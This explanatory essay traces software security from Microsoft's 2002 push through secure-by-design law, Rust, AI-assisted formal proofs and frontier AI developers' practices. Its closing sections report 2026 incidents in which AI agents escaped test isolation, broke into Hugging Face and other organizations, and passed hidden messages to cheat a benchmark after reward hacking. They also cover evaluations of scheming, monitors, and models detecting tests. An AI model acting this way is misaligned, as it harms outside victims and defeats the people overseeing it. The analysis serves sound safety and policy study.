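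Microsoft replied that it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for data flow diagrams. But drawing one is the first step in the threat modeling method that Microsoft had taught its engineers for two decades, and reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same level of detail. Two people who had helped build Microsoft's government cloud services said its engineers had struggled to map the systems because they were built on decades-old code. If so, Microsoft could not have properly modeled the threats to those systems.

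Schneier drew attention to the findings in April, in a post titled *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*. Most of the dispute took place before the Secure Future Initiative had time to change much, so the dispute mainly shows how much Microsoft needed to improve its security.

### The two drives compared

| | From 2002 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Worms on customers' machines, and doubts about .NET | Spies in Microsoft's cloud, and a critical government report |
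| Authority | Gates's memo; from 2004, reviewers who could hold up a release | Nadella's memo, executive pay, and reviews by executives and the board |
| What stopped | Windows development, for about two months | No comparable halt |
| What Microsoft measured | At first little; later, security bulletins | How many accounts, keys and systems had each protection |
| Who checked | Microsoft, and anyone who examined its products | Microsoft, the Review Board after one breach, and FedRAMP for some government services |

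Microsoft called the new program the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, an article on the technology site Thurrott, rejected a similar claim because Microsoft had stopped developing its main products in 2002 but did not do so this time. The second drive is still far larger by hours of work. A halt in development also works better for searching old code than for replacing keys, which must continue for as long as the service runs. But Microsoft could have held back new features while keeping its services running, as the Board suggested. Instead, it was hurrying to add AI to its products.

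Outsiders find the second drive much harder to check. In 2001 eEye's researchers found the flaw that Microsoft had missed in Windows XP by examining the software themselves, but outsiders can't examine the systems that guard Microsoft's keys. The company has become somewhat more open, and now gives public CVE numbers to some cloud flaws that it fixes without any action by customers. It published 53 of these between January and November 2025, out of a total of 1,096 CVEs.

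Government scrutiny has meanwhile weakened. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Review Board's members in January 2025. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees left, and the agency that houses it told ProPublica that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough".

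## Secure by design: moving responsibility onto software vendors, from 2023

The 2023 mail breach showed how little customers can do about a vendor's mistakes. Earlier, in March 2023, the Biden administration had published a national cybersecurity strategy that proposed moving the burden of security onto the organizations "most capable and best positioned to reduce risks for all of us", as quoted in Security MEA's *Secure by Design*. The strategy also asked Congress to make vendors liable for careless software, but Congress passed no such law before Biden left office. Officials took the name "secure by design" from the same tradition as Microsoft's SDL, but added that the vendor should be responsible for the result.

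### The argument and its weak points

The argument for moving responsibility onto vendors starts from the premise that users can't fix flaws in software. A company that runs Windows can't change its source code, and it can install a patch only after Microsoft has written one. Critics reply that customers cause many break-ins themselves by choosing weak passwords or ignoring patches. Code Red's victims, for example, had time to install the fix, though many didn't know they were running a web server. Customers can prevent some break-ins even though they can't fix the flaws, but the vendor's choices affect many of those break-ins too.

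The second premise is that vendors can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a vendor could find and remove a flaw before release for $200,000, and 50,000 customers would otherwise spend $40 each installing the patch. Those customers would spend $2 million in total, even if nobody exploited the flaw. This reasoning fails for volunteers who write open-source libraries, because they have no sales revenue to pay for an audit, and many would stop publishing if they could be sued. The usual answer is to put the duty on the company that sells a product containing the library, since it can check the code, pay for its upkeep or choose a different library.

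The third premise, from Anderson, is that the market doesn't reward vendors for security. The objection to fixing this with rules is that liability could slow innovation, as Mundie warned, and that small companies can less easily afford the lawyers and paperwork than their large competitors can. Some customers might also prefer a cheaper, riskier product. That preference is reasonable for a game on one person's phone, but less so for a device that attackers can use against other people.

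Even someone who accepts all three premises has to define a defect. If Microsoft were liable for every vulnerability it patches, no company could sell an operating system. But protecting every vendor that followed a recognized process would reward vendors for completing the required steps, even if their software remained insecure. A workable rule has to fall between these extremes, for example by making vendors liable only for flaws they could have prevented with well-known methods. Courts would then have to decide which methods were well known at the time.

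### The American pledge

CISA began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023, asking software makers to take ownership of their customers' security, be open about their failures, and make senior executives responsible for the work. CISA later compared the campaign to the improvement of car safety in the 1960s, when better designs saved more lives than responding to accidents did. The comparison is a better argument for legislation than for persuasion, because Congress made safety standards for new cars mandatory in 1966.

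In May 2024 CISA asked companies to sign a pledge with seven goals. Security Magazine's *CISA announces secure by design pledges from leading tech providers* (2024) reports 68 initial signers.

| Goal | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| More customers use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Only with the company's own figures |
| Fewer products have default passwords | Yes, by buying the product |
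| Whole classes of vulnerability become rarer | Partly, from published flaws |
| More customers install patches | Only with the company's own figures |
| The company publishes a policy that lets researchers test its products and report flaws | Yes |
| The company publishes complete and prompt CVE records | Partly; nobody outside sees the flaws it leaves out |
| Customers get better evidence of intrusions, such as logs | Yes, if they use the product |

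CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* was voluntary and not legally binding. Signers promised a good-faith effort over one year. Companies that made measurable progress were supposed to publish how they had done so, and those that made none were encouraged to tell CISA why.

When Jack Cable, who helped run the campaign, gave an interview to The Record, 248 companies had signed the pledge. Cable named three that he said were taking it seriously. Microsoft had expanded multi-factor authentication, Google had improved how it developed secure code, and Fortinet, which makes firewalls, had begun requiring customers to accept automatic security updates. Fortinet's change is the easiest to credit because it altered what every affected customer received. None of these examples shows that the pledge caused the change. Microsoft, for instance, had launched its Secure Future Initiative six months before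 it signed.

The pledge is hard to check because its terms let each signer decide how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate it. A company with 100 products could remove default passwords from five, publish a roadmap for the other 95, and truthfully report progress. Each signer also chose its own starting point and measure, so nobody can add up the results or rank the signers. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the companies' accounts but states that the agency endorses none of them. Cable said CISA planned to find a civil-society organization that could give an independent view.

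In 2025 key leaders of the campaign resigned. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". One person who knew the project well expected companies to push back if CISA promoted the pledge again. The administration also withdrew its predecessor's plan to check suppliers' security attestations. Yet the number of signers kept growing, reaching 367 by June 2026 according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). This vendor's blog post recommends the pledge to buyers as a source of questions for suppliers. That use is modest, but buyers can write the answers into a contract.

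### Europe's binding rules

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes similar demands compulsory. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. Its preamble gives two reasons: products have widespread vulnerabilities and get inconsistent updates, and buyers lack the information to choose secure ones, which is Anderson's used-car problem.

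The main duties will look familiar to anyone who has worked under the SDL. A manufacturer must:

- assess the product's security risks and take them into account from design to maintenance;
- sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and a limited attack surface;
- list its software components and check those that come from others;
- provide free security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time than that.

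Most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027, but reporting began on September 11, 2026. According to Sorena, manufacturers must now report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

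A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a vendor with €200 billion in sales, the maximum would be €5 billion. Authorities will rarely impose the maximum, but even a small fraction of it is more than CISA could threaten.

The act addresses the open-source objection by exempting developers who don't make money from their software. A manufacturer who builds that software into a product takes on the duties. Foundations and companies that provide sustained support to important projects are "stewards", with lighter obligations and no fines.

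The act leaves a bigger gap in cloud services. It covers a remote service only if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer is responsible for it. Even then, its requirements don't extend to the security of the manufacturer's whole network. Many of the failures behind the 2023 breach, such as Microsoft's neglect of its old key, would therefore probably fall under a separate EU directive on network security.

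The act punishes manufacturers but doesn't compensate anyone. Injured people can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly lists cybersecurity requirements among the factors courts must consider. A product isn't defective merely because a better version or an update came out later.

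Software licenses commonly disclaim responsibility for damage, but under the directive such a clause has no effect against an injured person. Only people can claim, not companies, so Blaster's corporate victims would have received nothing. People can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Professional property and data are excluded, and data theft isn't listed.

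### A flawed router under both laws

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €2 billion sells a home router in Germany in March 2028. The router's settings page has a buffer overflow and is open to the internet by default. A year later, criminals use the flaw to enter a family's network, erase the photos on a shared drive, and make the router flood an online shop with traffic.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company should have noticed during design that strangers could reach the router's settings page. Routers are on the act's list of "important" products, so the company must either follow recognized European standards in full or have an outside body assess the router. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also provide a fix for free and submit a final report within 14 days of the fix becoming available.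 The maximum fine is €50 million, and none of it goes to the family.

The family can sue under the liability directive for the cost of recovering the photos. If they show that the open settings page broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court presumes that the router was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The company can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminals. It may pay less, or nothing, if the family was also at fault, perhaps by turning off automatic updates and ignoring repeated warnings. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim against the importer.

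The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to believe for a buffer overflow, which programmers have known how to find for decades. The defense covers the whole period the manufacturer controls the product, including through updates, so it may become harder to use for other flaws too as AI gets better at finding them.

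The online shop can't claim under the directive because it is a company. Compensation therefore doesn't solve the old problem Hal Varian described, that badly protected machines harm others. Europe relies mainly on the act's security duties and fines to address that harm.

The outcome also depends on when the manufacturer placed that particular router on the EU market.

| Placed on the market | Must report attacks | Must meet the act's other duties | New liability rules |
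|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 9, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| December 9, 2026, to December 10, 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| From December 11, 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A substantial later modification can bring an older product under the new rules, as Product Law Perspective (2026) notes in the case of liability. Millions of old routers without such a modification will stay outside the rules for years.

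Neither law has been in force long enough to show results. The liability directive may deter less than it seems to. If 1,000 families each lose €800 and one in twenty sues, the company pays €40,000 plus legal costs, which is less than the cost of a thorough security review. But the directive lets someone sue on behalf of many victims, and a company facing all 1,000 claims would owe €800,000.

Britain's Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, sets out 14 principles for companies that sell software to organizations. They cover secure design, a protected build environment, maintenance, and communication with customers. Like CISA's pledge, the code is voluntary, but it is closer to the SDL because it describes how to develop software. For consumer devices, a law in force since April 2024 bans universal default passwords and requires manufacturers to state how long they will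 provide security updates. That law would cover the imaginary router, but only the code would apply to most business software.

### Languages that rule out memory errors

It is easier to argue that vendors have a duty to prevent flaws when they have a practical way to do it. Memory-safety flaws made up about 70 percent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities for over a decade, and the best-tested remedy is to stop writing new code in C and C++. Rust's compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it, and Rust programs check array bounds as they run. Programmers can still mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware directly.

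Google started using Rust in Android as an alternative to C and C++. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025, they made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Google (2024) explained that vulnerabilities "decay exponentially": most are in new or recently changed code, and their number falls as people find and fix them. If *λ* is the average lifetime of a flaw, the share that remains after *t* years is

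e^(−t/λ)

With an average lifetime of four years, half the flaws are gone after 2.8 years and 71 percent after five. A company that writes its new code in a safe language stops adding such flaws while the number of old ones falls.

But this curve describes the flaws that people found. AI has since found old flaws that suggest mature C code may still contain many that people would almost never have found. Google's strategy is still sound, but it leaves more danger in old code than the formula implies.

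Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code had historically had about 1,000 per million, which would mean 5,000 flaws in the same amount of code. The Rust rate is imprecise because it is based on one flaw, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if the true rate were 50 times higher, it would be a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

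That one flaw was a buffer overflow in the unsafe code of a program that decodes images. Google caught it before release. Android's memory manager would also have prevented anyone from exploiting it, because it puts inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory, so an overflow causes a crash. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

Google's figures also weaken the objection that security slows innovation. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. He compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers. But the engineers weren't assigned a language at random, so Rust may have gone to the easier projects. Learning Rust also takes time, and a small firm with a large C++ product would wait longer than Google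 for the benefits. Switching languages also wouldn't have stopped Microsoft's mail service from accepting the wrong kind of key.

### Proofs for code that already exists

Old C code needs a different remedy. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Until recently, few companies tried it because it took so much expert work, as it had for Windows's cursor code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal-methods firm, used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

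The team started from existing fuzz tests, each of which targets one entry point of a library. They turned each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement. The proof checker Rocq verified every step, so a mistake by Claude could make a proof fail but couldn't make Rocq accept a false one.

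Testing covers far fewer inputs than such a proof. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, and a fuzzer tries only a tiny fraction of them. A proof of this sort for the cursor code would have had to cover the kind of file that Microsoft's fuzzers never tried.

The project took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, according to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

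The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a kind of processor that few PCs or phones use, and to a model of how Linux behaves. They don't cover an application that calls a library through some other entry point. They also don't show that a library gives correct answers, since a program that always returned "yes" would pass if it never crashed.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argued in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying what to prove. Their employer sells verification services, but the point is sound. If the specification for a login page requires only that the page never crash, a proof won't reveal that the page accepts any password.

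Google DeepMind has taken on harder specifications. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for the type of processor in most phones. One property, forward secrecy, means that a thief who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the result depends on some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust, and a mistake in those lines could make a valid proof worthless.

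These projects also change the argument about open source, because an AI company or a manufacturer that uses a library can supply proofs that the library's volunteer maintainers could never have paid for.

### Who should do what: the August 2026 letter

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a worldwide effort against AI-enabled attacks. AI models had recently escaped from test environments and broken into several organizations, as Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, recounted. TechInformed later counted more than 150 signers. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, gives separate tasks to four groups:

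- **Every organization** should treat security as an urgent priority for its leaders, fix its worst weaknesses, and demand more of the software it buys, builds and deploys.
- **Security companies and their technology partners** should test defenses continuously against strong AI, share what they learn about attacks, and help operators of critical services install fixes.
- **Governments** should coordinate the response, pay for defense where hospitals, water utilities and the like can't, and impose costs on attackers.
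- **Frontier AI companies** should give defenders access to their models, along with money and training, make AI agents traceable, and report the flaws they find privately.

The letter has no separate list for software vendors. It includes them under "every organization", along with the hospitals that use their products. This is a step back from secure by design, which depends on treating vendors differently from their customers. The letter asks buyers to raise their standards, which could put pressure on vendors, but it sets no deadlines and does not mention liability or binding duties. Many of the signers sell software and would have to pay for such rules.

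There is a practical case for involving everyone. Attackers were already getting better tools, most of Europe's new duties were more than a year away, and rules for future products would not protect a water utility running ten-year-old software. Such a utility needs money and skilled help immediately. The letter asks governments and AI companies to provide both but doesn't say how much each should give.

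## What frontier AI developers have adopted from secure development

The August 2026 letter gave frontier AI companies a part in defending other people's software. They also need to build their own software securely, and they have borrowed much of their approach from the software industry. In their work, however, "security" covers two aims. One is to protect the company's systems and its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other aim, usually called safety, is to make the model itself behave well, for example by refusing to help build a weapon or by not deceiving its users.

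A company can protect a model's weights from theft without preventing the model from doing harm, or do the reverse. For example, a model whose weights are secure can still delete a customer's files. The two aims overlap when a model works inside the company as an agent, because a misbehaving agent could copy its own weights or switch off the software that monitors it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists information security as a separate risk from misuse and unintended behavior. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its reporting rules. It handles software vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps the flaw private while the company prepares a fix, and sends safety problems to other channels. One of these is a bounty program for faults in model behavior, which IT Brief New Zealand contrasted with traditional bounties for software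 flaws.

| SDL task | Protecting systems and weights | Making the model behave safely |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Applies directly | Needs new scenarios, including misbehavior by the model |
| Banned functions, code scanning | Apply to the code around the model | Hardly apply, since weights contain no readable instructions |
| Fuzzing | Applies directly | Becomes testing with large numbers of hostile requests |
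| Few rights by default | Applies to staff and programs | Applies to agents, and limits the harm they can do |
| Final Security Review | Applies directly | Becomes a decision about dangerous capabilities |
| Response | Patches | Filters, retraining or a return to an older model |

Fuzzing shows why the last column is harder. A fuzzer can detect crashes, but a harmful answer doesn't cause a crash, so a person or another model has to judge each answer.

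### Official guidance since 2023

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA, with agencies from 16 other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Like the SDL, the guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment, and maintenance. They advise developers to model threats, protect the model's weights, and test its security before release. They also advise treating a major update like a new version, because changes to the data or the model can alter the system's behavior.

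NIST's SP 800-218A, from July 2024, adds AI tasks to the Secure Software Development Framework. It recommends that developers check training data for poisoning (material an attacker has planted to change the model) and guard both data and weights against theft and tampering. The publication covers building a model but not running it.

Later documents have mostly extended this guidance rather than replaced it. Britain's January 2025 code of practice for AI security became the basis of a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, which also covers the disposal of old models and data. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI that includes defense against attackers who use AI. These documents mainly concern protecting systems. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on behavior. Developers who sign its safety and security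 chapter must write a safety framework, report on their models to the European Commission, and report serious incidents.

Much of this is voluntary, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards can matter in American courts, which judge negligence by what was reasonable and not only by what was usual. In a 1932 case, a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but a radio cost very little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer that skipped a cheap, well-known precaution could face the same argument, although the victim would still have to show that the precaution would have prevented the harm.

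### Four practices compared

**Threat modeling.** AI developers have to consider the program itself as a possible attacker, in addition to the people who attack it, whom STRIDE covers. For example, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of catastrophe if its models automated AI research. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in models, examine four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not tried it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

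The claims work like the layers of protection in Windows XP SP2, in that the failure of one need not be fatal. But they can fail together, because a model that hides its reasoning could both pass the tests and escape notice in daily use. To assess the risk of misuse by customers, developers test whether a model could help someone do harm. OpenAI says outside testers examined GPT-5's ability to plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

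The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. This is close to Microsoft's Final Security Review, in which executives also made the final decision.

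The thresholds resemble the bug bar, except that a Microsoft team could never relax its bar. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception allows the race for market share that Anderson described in 2001 to affect OpenAI's safety requirements. With it, OpenAI also acknowledges that one careful company can't keep a dangerous capability off the market by itself.

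**Bulletins.** Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how it was tested and what the tests found. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, included an outside assessment of strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which compared the model with its predecessor and with pre-release versions (Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the topics). Microsoft's bulletins came with patches, whereas system cards often describe weaknesses that remain. Incident reports, such as the assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 after its models broke into outside systems, are more like bulletins. But model misbehavior has no established counterpart to the CVE number, which makes it hard for outsiders to count repeated failures or compare companies.

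**Patches.** In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Within days it changed the model's standing instructions, then took about a day to restore the previous version. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is as frank as Howard's analysis of the cursor flaw. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores and a trial with users looked good. OpenAI afterward promised to let such concerns block a release.

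Nobody had to install that fix, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. In this respect AI companies are far better off than Microsoft was in 2003. They lose this advantage when they publish a model's weights, since they can't recall the copies. A company can also add a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Like the XP firewall, a filter makes a weakness harder to reach but leaves it in place. Retraining is meant to remove the weakness, but it may also change other behavior.

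### Who checks, and who can edit the report

Microsoft's security advisors could hold up a product, but they worked for Microsoft, and the public seldom saw their findings. In the second half of 2026, AI companies brought outsiders into their offices on nearly opposite terms.

| | Microsoft's advisors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Microsoft | METR | Their own organizations |
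| Power to hold up a release | Yes, unless executives overrule them | None | None |
| Public report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company's control over the report | Complete | Can require redactions in set categories; no veto over findings | Can ask for redactions and for time to fix problems before publication |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact.

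For METR's first large report under these arrangements, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

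When a British parliamentary committee asked why, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the material could speed up other developers' work. White declined to give the committee the full text but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which reviewed four companies, because hardly any of the hidden information was important to its conclusions. The speed of research is unusually hard to report on openly because the same facts are trade secrets and a measure of risk.

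Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison in September, before the details were public, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also cited METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. These are serious defects in a regulator, but METR reports that one of its employees still found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had missed, after spending three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring agents. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of such evaluators.

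OpenAI signed up four organizations for narrower tasks in November. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

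Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six unpaid weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

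Conversations with staff are another weak point. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report a refusal. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

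The right to delay a report comes from coordinated disclosure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, when it set out its principles for assessors, asked for time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a trick that gets past a filter, because others could use it at once. It makes much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that early would harm only the company's reputation.

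Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, and at the highest, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Several co-authors work for organizations that perform such assessments and would gain from more of them. The scale is still useful because it discourages readers from treating every outside review as equally strong. Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes.

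### Microsoft's draft code for its models

Microsoft has started to write down how its own models should behave in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The September draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

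Gates's 2002 memo set priorities for engineers, and this draft sets them for models. Some of it is easy to test. For example, a tester can order an agent to stop halfway through a job and see whether it does. The rule against workarounds is harder to test. If an agent lacks permission to open a file but finds the same figures in a backup it is allowed to read, some managers would call using the backup resourceful and others would call it a breach.

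### Where the comparison breaks down

As that example shows, no specification covers everything a model should do, whereas a buffer overflow is a flaw under almost any description of what a program should do. An explanation of how an exploit works may help a defender or an attacker, and both can ask for it in the same words.

A developer also cannot correct a model by adding a check in one place, as a programmer could with the cursor flaw. A model's tendency to flatter depends on a vast number of weights that also affect its other answers. Retraining may reduce the flattery but make the model worse at something nobody thought to retest.

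Models also behave differently from one run to the next, so a single clean test proves little. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate *p* is 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is about 5 percent. A developer that sees 1,000 clean runs can therefore be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar tasks a day would have 3,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

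Even three million runs are worth little if the model can recognize a test. A program that reads cursor files handles a fuzzer's file as it handles any other, but Apollo and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason not to rely on tests of the finished model. Another is that a model may do harm inside the company long before release. Lipner similarly complained that the Windows push of 2002 came when the design was already hard to change.

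Defenders of the comparison can answer that early software security had no good measures either. Microsoft's bulletin counts were hard to interpret, but turning off unneeded services and adding the /GS check still helped. Similarly, AI developers can restrict an agent's permissions without a reliable measure of the model's character.

Microsoft's testers could verify individual repairs in a way that AI developers often can't. They couldn't say how many flaws Windows contained, but they could send an overlong input to a repaired program and see whether that particular overflow was gone. With a model, developers can only estimate the probability that even a single repair has worked. They do have one advantage over the Microsoft of 2002, because they can keep records of what their models do in real work, where there are fewer signs that a model is being tested. Apollo's examination of internal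 use at OpenAI will depend on how many of those records Apollo gets to see.

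## Whether frontier AI developers face a moment like Microsoft's in 2002

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI then halted part of its work, as Microsoft had halted Windows development in 2002. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of the two episodes, but Microsoft's history suggests five conditions for a change of that kind:

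1. People can trace serious failures to the company's own product.
2. Customers or governments can make those failures costly.
3. The company's leaders are able and willing to stop other work.
4. Engineers know remedies that work.
5. Outsiders can see whether the remedies had any effect.

These conditions come from a single case, so they may not all be necessary. In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates named misuse by bad actors and disruption of the job market as AI's two big challenges for the next decade. He did not compare AI developers to Microsoft in 2002 or mention his memo from that year.

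### Failures that people can trace to the product

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate the tests from the internet, but the models got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Many copies of it, working as agents on separate tasks, left each other messages on an internal service and divided up the work. They were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers.

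OpenAI identified several causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. Many agents already had the answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it. A few agents refused to take part.

OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' traffic caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt the affected service without realizing what the agents had been doing there. The messages resumed within days. OpenAI had monitors that could detect such behavior, but they weren't running on these tests. The company later found that the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging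 Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, where it found similar cases. Reports about Meta and Google followed.

| Company | Outsiders affected | Disclosure | The company's view of its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and an application on another cloud platform | July 21 | Misaligned |
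| Anthropic | Three organizations in three incidents, and others in a fourth | July 30; the fourth in September | At first mainly an operational failure, later misaligned |
| Meta | One organization | August 5 | Still investigating in August |
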